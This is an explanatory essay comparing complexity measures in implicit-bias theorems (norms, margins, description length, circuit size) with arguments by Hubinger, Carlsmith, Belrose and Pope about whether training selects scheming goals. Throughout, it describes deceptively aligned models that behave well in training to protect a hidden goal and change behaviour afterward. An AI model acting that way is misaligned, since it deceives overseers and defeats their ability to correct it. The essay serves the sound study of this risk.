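# Complexity measures in implicit-bias theorems and in arguments about which goals AI training selects

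## Background: how training picks one solution among many that fit

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Modern networks usually have more weights than there are training examples, so many settings of the weights match the examples equally well but can produce different outputs on other inputs. The training process determines which of these settings the network ends up with.

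Two groups of researchers have ideas about what determines which solution training picks. Learning theorists have proved, mostly for simple networks, that training tends towards solutions with small weights, wide margins or similar properties. Some writers on AI safety argue that training tends towards goals that are short to describe or quick to compute, and they draw conclusions about whether an AI system that behaves well in training would continue to do so afterwards. Both groups talk about "simplicity", but they have different numerical measures of it in mind.

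### Weights and gradient descent

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, break a training run into four parts. The architecture fixes how inputs and weights combine into an output. The dataset supplies the examples. The loss is a single number for how badly the outputs miss their targets. The last part is a learning rule, along with a starting point, which is usually a random draw. The standard learning rule is gradient descent: work out in which direction the loss rises fastest, take a small step the opposite way, and repeat. In symbols,

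$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t),$$

where $\theta$ is the list of weights, $L$ is the loss, $\nabla L$ is the direction of steepest rise and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. In practice each step usually looks at a small random batch of the data (this is *stochastic* gradient descent).

Even a model with two weights can fit its training data perfectly in many ways that give different answers on new inputs. Suppose the model multiplies its first input by $w_1$, multiplies its second by $w_2$, and adds the results. The training data hold a single example, with inputs 1 and 2 and correct answer 1. Any pair with $w_1 + 2w_2 = 1$ is then a perfect fit. There are infinitely many such pairs, including (1, 0), (0, 0.5), (0.2, 0.4) and (−99, 50). On the new input (1, 0), these four give the answers 1, 0, 0.2 and −99.

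With half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent from (0, 0) moves the weights to (0.1, 0.2), then to (0.15, 0.3), and they converge to (0.2, 0.4). Every step is along (1, 2) because that is the only training example, so gradient descent can't reach any other perfect fit from this start. If it starts from (1, 0), the weights don't move because the error is already zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) uses the same equation as a toy case.

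Real networks have the same freedom on a much larger scale. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied networks that read seven yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. The inputs have 128 possible combinations. If a network is trained on 64 of them, $2^{64}$ functions (about 18 billion billion) fit the training data perfectly, one for each way of filling in the other 64 answers. A learner that picked among these functions at random would do no better than chance on the unseen half. The networks did much better than chance when the target function was simple.

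Image classifiers are just as unconstrained. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes a well-known 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues gave training images random labels. Standard networks fitted the random labels nearly perfectly, as they did the true ones. The same networks predicted new images well when trained on the true labels, so something other than the architecture steered training away from solutions that fit the data but predict badly.

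*Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learning process pick one solution over another when both fit the training data. Part of it comes from the architecture, and part may come from a penalty that designers add deliberately. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives an example of such a penalty. If a polynomial with many high-order terms is fitted to points on a straight line, many settings of its coefficients produce a curve through every point. With a larger penalty on higher-order terms, the straight line is selected because it fits the data with the smallest penalty. *Implicit bias* is the part of the inductive bias that comes from the training algorithm and its starting point, without a penalty in the loss. The toy model reached (0.2, 0.4) because of implicit bias.

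The most common deliberate penalty is *weight decay*, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. In the version described in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026), each update subtracts from every weight a fraction of itself equal to the learning rate times a constant. A value of 0.1 has become a rough default for that constant in language model pretraining. Weight decay can also break ties. In the toy model, plain gradient descent leaves (1, 0) where it is, but slight weight decay moves it along the line of perfect fits until it is close to (0.2, 0.4). Researchers used to think of weight decay mainly as a way to make networks predict better on new data. Han and colleagues report that in today's large pretraining runs, which often pass over the data only once, it mainly keeps the optimisation stable.

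Designers therefore influence the weights only indirectly, by choosing the conditions of training. Daniel Kunin, one of the survey's lead authors, said in a conversation published by the AI company Imbue that "our choices don't directly go into the final product".

### Colour or shape

Solutions that fit the same training can look like different aims. In one experiment, an agent learns to move through small mazes to reach a yellow line. Both "go to the yellow thing" and "go to the line" fit this training. The experimenters then put the agent in a maze with no yellow line, only a yellow gem and a red line. It should head for the gem if it learned the first goal and for the red line if it learned the second.

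Di Langosco and colleagues ran this experiment in 2022 and found that the agent generally chose the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated it in a simpler maze. This cut a training run from 40 hours to 40 minutes and let them train over 1,000 agents. In the basic version they trained 100 agents, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the initial weights and the order of random events. Most preferred the yellow gem, though several had no preference and navigated just as well. When the red line was replaced with a green one, many agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem.

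That makes little sense if the two possible lessons were "yellow" and "line". But the agents received images as three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is red plus green. An agent could learn to find the yellow line through the red grid, the green grid or both. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that this arbitrary choice explained most of the apparent preference for colour or shape. They tested the idea on plain black backgrounds, and an agent's preference between a green and a red line accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. That link is fairly strong, though weaker than they had expected. Many agents had probably learned something that was not on the human list of candidates, colour and shape, and such a list has to be right before anyone can use simplicity to rank the possible outcomes of training.

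This also happens outside toy mazes. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that changing only the random seed used to train an image classifier can produce a model with substantially different results on stress tests.

Still, colour often beats shape. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), Hermann and Lampinen trained image networks on pictures where colour and shape each predicted the label perfectly. Afterwards they could read colour from the network's internal activity almost without error, but shape much less well. One explanation is that colour is easier to compute, since, as *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018) points out, a single pixel is enough to identify it. Hermann and Lampinen's results suggest another explanation, because the feature that won was already easier to read from the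 network before training, when its weights were still random. So "colour is simpler" might be a fact about the task or about where training started. Both explanations predict that colour wins here, so this example cannot decide between them.

### What there is to measure

A trained network can be described in at least three ways: as a list of weights, as a function from inputs to outputs (for example, from pictures of mazes to moves), and as an algorithm, the series of internal steps that turns each input into an output. Simon and colleagues similarly distinguish the physics, biology and psychology of deep learning, and compare this to the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the physical implementation of a computation, the procedure it follows and what it computes. Every measure of simplicity in this debate starts from one of the three descriptions, and most of the problems arise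 in moving from one description to another.

The most familiar measure on the weights is the *norm*, a single number for the size of the whole list. The usual norm is the square root of the sum of squares, which is about 0.45 for (0.2, 0.4) and 0.5 for (0, 0.5). Another norm is the sum of the absolute values, which is 0.6 for the first list and 0.5 for the second.

A classifier's *margin* is how far the closest training example lies on the correct side of the boundary, after rescaling by the size of the weights. If the only examples are a "no" at −1 and a "yes" at 3 on a number line, a boundary at 1 has a margin of 2 and a boundary at 0 has a margin of 1. Rescaling is needed because doubling all the weights of such a classifier doubles its scores without moving the boundary.

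The *rank* of a weight matrix is the number of independent directions among its rows. A matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) has rank 1, since the second row is twice the first. If the 4 were a 5, the rank would be 2.

Other measures depend only on the function, not on the weights that produce it. One is *frequency*, which is how rapidly the output oscillates as the input changes. For example, $\sin(50x)$ has fifty times the frequency of $\sin(x)$.

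*Description length*, or Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the function. Each of Mingard and colleagues' seven-input functions is a table of 128 answers. If every answer is "no", a very short program can produce the table. If coin tosses decided the answers, the shortest program is almost certainly about as long as the table. No general method exists for finding the shortest program, so Mingard and colleagues used a stand-in based on how well the table compresses. The length also depends on the programming language, and Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that a change of encoding can make a short hypothesis long, or the reverse.

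*Circuit size* is the smallest number of logic gates that computes the function. Computing whether two bits differ takes one exclusive-or (XOR) gate, or four gates if only NAND gates are available. In a second set of experiments, Hermann and Lampinen used a similar measure, grading a feature's difficulty by the smallest network that could extract it. A single linear layer was enough for their easy feature, but the hard one required an XOR, which takes at least one more layer.

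*Parameter volume* is the probability that weights drawn at random from a given distribution implement a particular function. It is a property of the function, but it depends on the architecture. For example, a model might multiply its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$, where each weight can be −1, 0 or 1. Of the nine settings, five give the function that always outputs zero, two return the input unchanged, and two flip its sign. If all nine are equally likely, the zero function has a volume of 5/9.

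Finally, *running time* is the number of steps an algorithm takes, and it can differ between algorithms that compute the same function. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time takes 99 additions, while the formula $100 \times (100 + 1) / 2$ gives the same sum in three operations.

A function's description length and circuit size are minimums over every program or circuit that could compute it. A network may compute a function with a very short description using a long and wasteful algorithm, so a low score for the function does not guarantee that the network's algorithm is simple.

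### When one measure can stand in for another

Different weights can compute the same function. In the model that multiplies by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$, now with any real numbers allowed, both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) return the input unchanged, but their norms are about 1.4 and 10. Comparing weight norm with description length therefore requires turning the norm into a property of functions. The natural way is to take the smallest norm of any weights that compute the function. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) claims a tight link of this kind, which suggests that the two measures may be connected even though they look unrelated.

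Suppose a theorem proves that training prefers solutions low in measure A, and an argument depends on training preferring solutions low in measure B. The theorem supports the argument only if A and B rank the disputed solutions that fit the training data in the same order. They can rank other functions differently.

Even two norms can rank the same solutions differently. Of the two perfect fits (0.2, 0.4) and (0, 0.5), the first has the smaller Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squares), but the second has the smaller sum of absolute values. Measures from different families can disagree much more. The function $\sin(1{,}000{,}000x)$ has a very short program and an enormous frequency, while a gentle freehand curve has low frequencies but may take pages of numbers to specify. A bias towards low frequency would therefore favour the curve, and a bias towards short programs would favour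 the sine wave.

Of the solutions that training could select, goals matter most for AI safety, because many different goals could lead a capable system to behave equally well in training. Arguments about which goal training selects usually compare goals by description length or running time. The best-known implicit-bias theorems instead explain which solution training reaches "in terms of margins or norms", as *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD* (2025) puts it.

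Using the word "simplicity" for different properties makes the gap between them easy to overlook. Sterkenburg and colleagues complain that low norm, smoothness and low Kolmogorov complexity are all called simplicity, and that the shared name is then treated as support for conclusions that would need a theorem. They are criticizing the inference from "training finds simple solutions" to "so networks predict well", but their complaint applies at least as well to an inference from small weights to simple goals.

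Deep-learning theorists do not regard the matter as settled either. The April 2026 survey by Simon and colleagues lists ten open directions for the field. The third is whether deep learning implicitly minimises some notion of functional complexity and, if so, which one: "Kolmogorov, circuit, weight norm, or something else". They note that a bias towards simple functions is widely believed to exist, but that theorists have characterised it precisely only in highly specific settings.

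## The case that training favours simple goals, and what it needs

Years before that survey, some writers on AI safety used description length to reason about which goals training selects. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considered networks that search through plans for the ones that score best on an internal objective. Training selects such a network for its outputs, not its objective, so its objective may differ from the *training objective*, which is whatever the training process rewards.

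Hubinger and colleagues worried most about a network that behaves well in training to protect a different goal. In their example, a robot on a three-by-three grid runs five times, and training can change it only after the first two runs. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its goal is to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. If it heads straight for B, training replaces its goal, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two runs and then to B, it reaches B three times. A robot that understands this will go to A for as long as training lasts. Hubinger and colleagues call it deceptively aligned. Ajeya Cotra, another AI safety researcher, named such models *schemers*.

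A robot whose goal really is corner A makes the same moves in the first two runs. It and the schemer behave identically in training, so which of them training produces depends on the inductive bias. The "behavioral selection model", published in December 2025 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also starts from the observation that AIs with very different motivations can all behave in ways that training rewards. A *goal-selection argument* is an argument about which of these motivations training will favour.

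### Description length in 2019

Hubinger and colleagues first use description length to explain why a network would search for plans at all. Suppose training rewards a network for getting through one long maze. A list of every turn is long, but a general method for solving mazes is fairly short. If training favours short programs, it might produce a network that can solve any maze, even though the network only saw one.

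They then apply the same reasoning to goals. Many goals fit the training data, but few of them agree with the training objective everywhere else, so some of those that disagree will probably be shorter to describe than any that agree. They use evolution as an example. Humans who cared directly about spreading their genes would have needed an inborn model of DNA, which early humans had no way to observe. Caring about food and pain requires much less inborn modelling, because both relate directly to the senses.

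More varied training could rule out the shorter goals, but there may be many of them. There are $2^n - 1$ bit strings shorter than $n$ bits, so a training objective that takes 20 bits to write down could have over a million shorter alternatives. This is why Hubinger and colleagues expect ruling them out to get exponentially harder as the training objective gets longer.

A schemer's description can also be shorter because it doesn't have to store the whole training objective. It can gather clues about the objective from its surroundings each time it runs, whereas a model that has the objective as its own goal must contain all of it from the start. But a model whose goal is "find out what the training objective is, and do that" can also rely on those clues, without any deception. Hubinger and colleagues called this model corrigibly aligned in 2019 and gave it the same advantage in description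 length as the schemer.

Hubinger and colleagues say all this matters only "to the extent that a base optimizer is selecting based on description length", where the base optimizer is the training process. They expect such selection because of penalties on the weights, restrictions on the architecture, limited network size, and evidence that networks tend to fit simple functions even without a penalty. Smaller weights may not mean shorter programs, but the paper puts both under "simplicity bias" without arguing for a connection. They concede that realistic training is less clear-cut than a search for the shortest source code.

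### Three models that behave alike

Evan Hubinger developed the argument in a talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). He assumes that training is varied enough to force a model to understand exactly what its trainers want. In one experiment, for example, an agent learned to run to the right-hand edge of the screen because the gold coin was always there. Trainers can correct that by moving the coin. Hubinger supposes that after enough such corrections, only models that fully understand the training objective remain. These models can still differ in why they pursue it.

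He compares three classes of model, using an analogy from Buck Shlegeris in which God wants humans to follow the Bible. An *internally aligned* model has the training objective as its own goal, like Jesus Christ, who follows the Bible because he wants the same things as God. A *corrigibly aligned* model has a pointer to the training objective as its goal, like Martin Luther, who wants to do whatever the Bible turns out to say. The schemer is like Blaise Pascal, who follows the Bible because he wants to stay out of hell.

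Hubinger begins by counting one Christ, several Luthers (they can point to the Bible in different ways), and a great many Pascals, because almost any long-term goal gives a reason to play along. He uses this count as a first estimate of simplicity, because it takes fewer bits to single out a large class than a small one. A class containing an eighth of all the models takes three bits, one for each halving. Xu (2020) had already used the same count in *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?*, and Belrose and Pope (2024) reject this way of reasoning altogether in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*.

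Even if the count is right, it doesn't show that any particular schemer is simple. Saying that a murderer is a man takes less information than saying that he is a man with brown hair and a dog, but the shorter description doesn't make any of the suspects simpler.

Hubinger's more concrete version avoids this problem. He divides a model into a world model (what it knows), an optimisation procedure (how it finds plans) and an objective (what the plans are for). If $K$ stands for description length, then

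$$K(\text{model}) \approx K(\text{world model}) + K(\text{optimisation procedure}) + K(\text{objective}).$$

All three classes have to understand the world and plan well, so he treats the first two terms as equal across the classes and compares only the objectives. He uses the shortest objective in each class, on the grounds that it represents the whole class well if training strongly favours short descriptions.

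An internally aligned model has to encode the full training objective. A corrigibly aligned model has to encode only the shortest pointer that always leads to that objective. Hubinger's example is a duckling that treats the first thing it sees as its mother. This pointer is short, but it fails if the duckling sees a human first, and a pointer that never fails will be longer. The schemer needs only the shortest possible long-term goal, such as more paperclips or more gold coins.

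The schemer's objective therefore stays the same length as the training objective gets more complicated, while the other two grow. Suppose, for illustration, that the shortest long-term goal takes 100 bits. The internally aligned model is then shorter than the schemer if the training objective takes 50 bits, but 4,900 bits longer if it takes 5,000. Hubinger concludes that training should eventually favour the schemer as training objectives get more complicated, though he counts scheming's extra computation as a point against it. He is less worried about language-model pretraining, partly because its objective, predicting text, is simple.

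One assumption in this comparison is that long-term goals are short to describe. Xu's reason for thinking so is that "care about apples" is a simpler goal than "care about apples in this episode but not in others", where an episode is one run of the training task. This is plausible if a model's goals resemble English sentences with optional clauses. It is less obvious if a goal begins as a habit tied to the task, such as finishing up when time is short, because such a habit has no natural extension to the distant future.

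Hubinger argues that the schemer has an advantage, but he does not know how large it is. He describes alignment as some number of bits "underwater", and says the number might be 10 or 10,000. If each extra bit of length halves the chance that training picks a model, 10 bits means odds of about 1,000 to 1 against the aligned model. He thinks a modest fix, such as combining several separately trained models, might overcome that. With 10,000 bits, the odds against it are more than 10^3000 to 1, and training itself might have to change fundamentally. In a later comment he added that a gap of only one or two bits, in either direction, would surprise him for almost any training setup.

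### Whether a schemer gets the training objective for free

Robert Kirk, in a comment on *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, objected to treating the two world models as equally long and then counting the length of the training objective only against the aligned model. A schemer has to do well in training, so its world model must contain a full specification of the training objective. It also needs a pointer to that specification to make plans that satisfy it. This may make the schemer's world model longer than the aligned model's, in which case Hubinger has left out the extra length. Or both world models may contain the specification, in which case the aligned model's goal can also refer to it, which adds little length.

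Hubinger had answered a similar question during the talk, when someone suggested that a schemer must be more complex because it needs its own goal plus a model of the training process. His reply relies on the difference between the weights, which training sets, and the activations, which are temporary numbers the network computes for each input. A schemer can use its general knowledge to work out what its trainers want whenever it needs to, so the answer can appear in the activations without being stored in the weights. Scheming takes more computation, but on this view it doesn't take a longer description.

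This is a good reply to the charge that Hubinger left out some of the schemer's complexity, but it doesn't restore the schemer's full simplicity advantage. If a schemer can work out the training objective from general knowledge, so can a model whose goal is to do whatever that reasoning recommends. Hubinger would call this second model a Luther and the schemer a Pascal, so the comparison is now between the complexity of Luther's pointer and that of Pascal's goal of making paperclips.

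Hubinger's reason for thinking the pointer must be long is that it has to pick out the right thing from many near misses, such as whatever a certain person says or whatever is in a certain computer's memory. A schemer doesn't need a precise pointer in its goal, because any long-term goal gives it a reason to work out which reading its trainers have in mind. But this makes the schemer's goal simpler only by the extra length of a good pointer, which could be far less than the length of the whole training objective. Neither Hubinger nor Kirk estimates that extra length.

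### Two ways for simplicity to matter

Joe Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, did try to estimate it in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He gives scheming a probability of about 25% in a somewhat better-than-human model that has coherent goals, understands its own situation and went through standard training on long, varied tasks. But the simplicity argument contributes little to that figure.

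Part of his complaint is that "training favours simplicity" can mean two things. Simplicity might be a *contributor to reward*. A simpler goal takes up fewer of the network's parameters (its weights), which leaves more for everything else, so the model performs better. On this reading, training selects only for reward. Simplicity might instead be an *extra criterion*, so that training favours the simpler of two models that earn the same reward, and only this would be an inductive bias.

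Hubinger told Carlsmith that these are two perspectives on the same question. Carlsmith thought the choice between them might still matter. He imagines a buyer who is looking very hard for the cheapest house but also has some other, obscure preferences. To predict the buyer's choice, he would look at the prices. For the same reason, he finds the contributor reading more convincing for simplicity.

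The two readings also suggest different measures. Hubinger's official measure is the length of the code needed to rewrite the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. On the contributor reading, the measure is the number of parameters the network uses, and a network might need many parameters or few to implement a short Python program.

The case also needs a reason why training would apply an extra criterion of simplicity to goals. Hubinger explains simplicity bias in general by saying that patterns in the real world tend to be simple, so learners with this bias predict better. Carlsmith points out that this explanation doesn't easily apply to goals. A simple theory of the weather is more likely to be true, but there is no true goal for a model to discover (unless some form of moral realism is right). Training might still favour simple goals as a side effect of favouring simple theories,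 but that claim would need its own evidence.

### How small the differences might be

In Carlsmith's first estimate, which is deliberately generous to the simplicity argument, a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters on average, so a schemer that avoided storing "honesty" in its goal would save at most a millionth of the model's capacity.

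The real simplicity advantage should be much smaller, because a schemer has to understand honesty anyway in order to fake it. The comparison should count only the extra complexity needed to turn a concept the model already has into a goal. Carlsmith compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may be the more complex concept, but it isn't clear that someone who understands both needs more machinery to pursue it than to pursue pleasure.

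To salvage the simplicity argument, Carlsmith imagines a model that stores its concepts in a numbered list. Suppose the training objective is number 12,634, reward itself is number 35,364, and at least one goal that would motivate scheming is among the first 100. In binary, the training objective's number takes 14 bits, reward's takes 16, and the schemer's goal's takes at most 7, so the schemer's goal is at least 7 bits shorter than either of the others. Carlsmith thinks this is probably the best form of the argument, though he doubts that models really store concepts this way.

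He also sketches an upper limit on how many extra parameters a model needs to point to an ordinary concept. If a model has $2^{50}$ concepts (about a million billion), 50 bits are enough to give each one its own label. At one parameter per bit, pointing to an ordinary concept takes at most about 50 more parameters than pointing to the one that needs the fewest. Those 50 parameters are one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

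Whether 50 bits is a small difference depends on which of Carlsmith's readings is right. If simplicity matters only because it frees up parameters, 50 spare parameters in a trillion will hardly affect the reward. But if the probability that training picks a model halves for every extra bit, 50 bits means odds of about a million billion to one in favour of the simpler goal. Carlsmith calls the difference very small, which is fair on the first reading, and he explicitly declines to assume that training follows a halving rule. Someone who does assume it could accept all his numbers and still expect a schemer. Better estimates of the lengths of goals won't settle this, because the disagreement is about how much a difference in length affects which model training selects.

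A saving of 50 parameters is so small that very little extra machinery would cancel it, so the terms that Hubinger treated as equal also matter. Schemers have to reason about when to play along and when to stop. Carlsmith suggests that this might take extra parameters as well as extra time, especially if real models don't store a goal in one separate place.

He also questions the kind of schemer the argument predicts. If training selects strongly for simple goals, and the route it takes doesn't matter, the result should be a schemer with the simplest possible long-term goal. If that goal is "maximise hydrogen", a model trained only on collecting gold coins should end up wanting hydrogen, even though hydrogen never came up in training. Carlsmith doubts this, and most stories about schemers instead involve goals with some link to training, such as collecting gold coins for ever. Perhaps concepts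 that are important in training become simpler to use as goals, but that would also benefit the training objective and reward, which are especially important in training.

### What a theorem would have to show

A theorem about implicit bias is relevant only to the extra-criterion reading. The contributor reading depends on how much a few spare parameters can increase reward, which is a question for experiments. To support or refute the simplicity argument for schemers, a theorem would have to meet four conditions.

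1. It must order algorithms or goals, and not only fits to data. A theorem about which line training draws between two groups of points ranks lines. The simplicity argument needs a ranking of models that give the same answers in training for different internal reasons. A ranking of whole functions might be enough, if it covers the inputs on which a schemer would start to behave differently.

2. It must bear on behaviour outside training. Many results in learning theory are about accuracy on new examples from the same source as the training data. A schemer does well on those too. The robot on the grid gives itself away only in the third run, when training is over.

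3. It must resolve differences as small as those between goals. Suppose that a theorem fixes a model's description length to within 1%, and that the description is a trillion bits long. The remaining uncertainty is about ten billion bits, and the goals may differ by 50. Theorists usually ignore constants, including the one that depends on the choice of programming language, but here a constant could reverse the ranking.

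4. It must hold for training as people actually do it, with deep networks, random batches, a limited number of steps, and fine-tuning (further training that starts from the pretrained weights). A theorem about which perfect fit training approaches after unlimited time may not apply to a pretraining run that stops well short of one.

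## The case that program and circuit priors do not apply to neural networks

All four conditions depend on the assumption that it makes sense to measure description length in a neural network. The machine-learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope disagree. Simplicity arguments draw on a theory of *priors*, which are weightings over possible answers before any data come in. A program prior gives more weight to shorter programs, a circuit prior to circuits with fewer gates, and a speed prior to programs that finish in fewer steps. These priors can rank candidates only if the candidates differ in length, size or running time, respectively.

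### A circuit of fixed size

Designers choose a network's layers and connections before training starts. The network then performs the same additions and multiplications in the same order, whatever its weights. In the discussion under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose described deep learning as a search over "parameters of an arithmetic circuit of fixed structure, size, and runtime". She concluded that program, circuit and speed priors do not apply.

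A network with a million 16-bit weights takes up 16 million bits both before and after training, whether it has learned to pursue gold coins or paperclips. If every candidate has the same length, a preference for shorter candidates can't favor one over another.

Ivan Vendrov raised a similar objection to Hubinger's older argument that if the smallest circuit for some task works by searching through plans, then one can construct a task whose smallest circuit is deceptive. Vendrov replied that gradient descent holds time and memory fixed and selects for a low L2 (Euclidean) norm, not for small circuits. Theorems support the claim about the norm only for certain networks and losses. Vendrov added that someone could probably make a similar construction for the L2 norm, and that his real disagreement was with the premise that search is the most efficient method. He didn't work out the construction,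 but if it is possible, replacing circuit size with the norm doesn't remove the worry about deception.

### Why counting predicts that networks memorise

In their essay, Belrose and Pope mainly criticise the argument that training will probably produce a schemer because there are more possible schemers than non-schemers. They answer with a parody of it. A network that predicts new examples well has to compute a fairly specific function, while a network that only memorises its training data can do anything on new examples. There are therefore more memorisers, so training should produce one.

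Their example is adding two numbers between 0 and 9,999. There are 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions from questions to answers is

$$19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000} \approx 10^{430{,}100{,}828}.$$

Caballero and colleagues trained a network on 992 of these questions in 2022. About $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ functions answer all 992 correctly. As with Mingard and colleagues' yes-or-no functions, almost all of them fail on the rest, yet trained networks learn to answer new questions. The counting argument also implies that larger networks should do worse, since they can compute more of the bad functions, but wider networks usually do better.

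The random-label experiment suggested that networks can compute the bad functions. Belrose and Pope cite a more direct test by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded classifiers for failing on a set of held-out examples. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data. Many had weights close to those that ordinary training finds. In one case, ordinary training found a solution with 98.5% accuracy on new data, even though many nearby solutions scored below 53%.

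Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, the rule that outcomes get equal probability unless there is a reason to favour some of them. The probabilities this rule gives depend on how one divides up the outcomes. The post *counting arguments in ai safety* illustrates this with a random chord, a straight line joining two points on a circle. The probability that the chord is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle is 1/3 if the chord joins two random points on the circle, 1/2 if its distance from the centre is random, and 1/4 if its midpoint is random. The problem has no right answer until someone says how the chord is drawn. Similarly, a count of possible goals gives no probability until someone says how training picks among them.

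### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith, whose report supplied the counting argument that the essay attacks, replied that some arguments for scheming, such as the simplicity argument, assume that training has a particular bias, while others start from uncertainty about what training favours. On the looser argument from uncertainty, many goals would motivate scheming, while non-scheming goals have to be more specific to earn high reward. Carlsmith has no strong reason to think that training favours the non-scheming goals, so he thinks scheming deserves a substantial probability.

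He defends this looser argument by imagining Bob, who ate out in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. With no other information, it's a good guess that Bob ate Chinese food. The week before, Bob also went out in a city with 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and he played golf. Counting venues would have wrongly predicted the cinema, but that is little evidence about whether Bob avoids Chinese food. Likewise, the fact that networks don't memorise need not be much evidence about whether they scheme.

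Belrose and Pope think the looser argument still relies on indifference, now over a set of "ways" to become a schemer. That set is ill-defined because goals, unlike the restaurants in Carlsmith's analogy, don't come in ready-made units. The analogy is a decent reason not to dismiss scheming, but it can't give scheming a particular probability.

The failure of the parody could still count against schemers, if networks that generalise share some property with non-schemers that schemers lack. Carlsmith asks what this property is. The obvious candidate is simplicity, but that brings back the argument that schemers have simpler goals. Consistent behaviour during and after training isn't enough, because a schemer pursues the same goal throughout.

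Belrose and Pope suggest other candidates. They say that networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. But ordinary competence also requires sensitivity to small changes, since adding "not" to a question can reverse the correct answer. They also describe modern networks as ensembles of shallower ones, which would be poor at the long chains of if-then reasoning that scheming seems to need. A commenter pointed out that systems built on language models already carry out long chains of reasoning by running the network many times.

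Their second parody, aimed at simplicity, is weaker than the first. They say a memorising network could give the same answer to every new question, so a bias towards simplicity should favour memorising. Carlsmith replied that fitting the training data and then switching to a constant doesn't look simple. The program would need a way to tell training questions from new ones, which takes extra bits.

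The essay concludes that the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Even a complete refutation of the counting argument wouldn't justify a number that low without positive evidence that training disfavours schemers. Carlsmith said he would rather see that evidence developed than argue further about indifference.

### Counting programs instead of functions

Hubinger agrees that counting functions gives absurd results, but he thinks we should count programs instead. Suppose some data points lie on a straight line. Only one straight-line function passes through them, along with a vast number of wiggly ones. But many programs compute the straight line, because one can take a short program that computes it and add any amount of code that has no effect.

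Another commenter gave a numerical example, treating a network as a computer file of one megabyte, or 8 million bits. A lookup table that memorises the training data fills half the file and leaves 4 million bits free, so $2^{4{,}000{,}000}$ files contain it. A general method that fits in a kilobyte leaves 7,992,000 bits free for meaningless comments, so $2^{7{,}992{,}000}$ files contain it. Counting files therefore overwhelmingly favours the general method and no longer predicts that networks memorise.

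The same idea underlies Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction that considers every possible program and can't be carried out on a real computer. If a computer is fed an endless series of coin tosses as its program, a particular program of $n$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-n}$, which is the halving rule that Carlsmith declined to assume. Hubinger calls this indifference, since every bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Belrose objects that it strongly favors short programs. Both descriptions fit the same mathematics, and the important question is whether a network's weights work anything like a program's bits.

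Hubinger then used this kind of count to defend the argument about schemers. Suppose the aligned goal takes $a$ bits to specify, $l$ bits are enough to make a goal long-term, and $b$ more bits determine which long-term goal it is. If any long-term goal leads to scheming, those $b$ bits can take any value. Schemers then get a share of about $2^{-l}$ and aligned models about $2^{-a}$, so schemers get the larger share whenever $l < a$.

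For instance, let $a$ be 50, $l$ be 40 and $b$ be 30. Each complete schemer takes 70 bits, 20 more than the aligned model, but together the schemers are about a thousand times as probable as the aligned model. This version is better than a comparison of the shortest goals because it doesn't require any individual schemer to be simple.

It requires $l$ to be smaller than $a$, and nobody in the discussion measured either. A commenter noted that the calculation allows for only one non-scheming goal, although many goals closely tied to reward might do just as well in training. Hubinger agreed and said such complications make the problem harder to model.

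The calculation also assumes that a network stores its goal separately from the machinery that pursues it. Belrose and Pope doubt this because training a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling one from reusable modules. Their argument isn't decisive either, since another commenter replied that evolution also shaped organisms as wholes, and they ended up very modular.

Hubinger overstated one criticism when he said that the essay's counting didn't correspond to any well-defined mathematical object. The functions from 100 million questions to 19,999 answers form a well-defined finite set. The parody was meant to show that giving them all equal probability is a terrible model of training.

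Hubinger also said that he had never meant to count functions, which seems inconsistent with his talk's claim that there is essentially one Christ. If the count is over settings of the weights instead, no class has just one member, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the function. A layer of only ten units can be reordered in 3,628,800 ways. He answered that the talk presented the argument at a very high level.

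### Is there a fixed-size version?

This does not yet answer Belrose's complaint that networks all have the same size. Hubinger replied that it is "trivially easy" to restrict the formalism to algorithms of a fixed size, and that he usually does so. He added that his criticism of the parody never depended on Solomonoff induction. He had used description length because it is easy to reason about, though he called it "egregiously wrong" about some aspects of networks. He said any other formalism would work if it was consistent and predicted that networks generalise.

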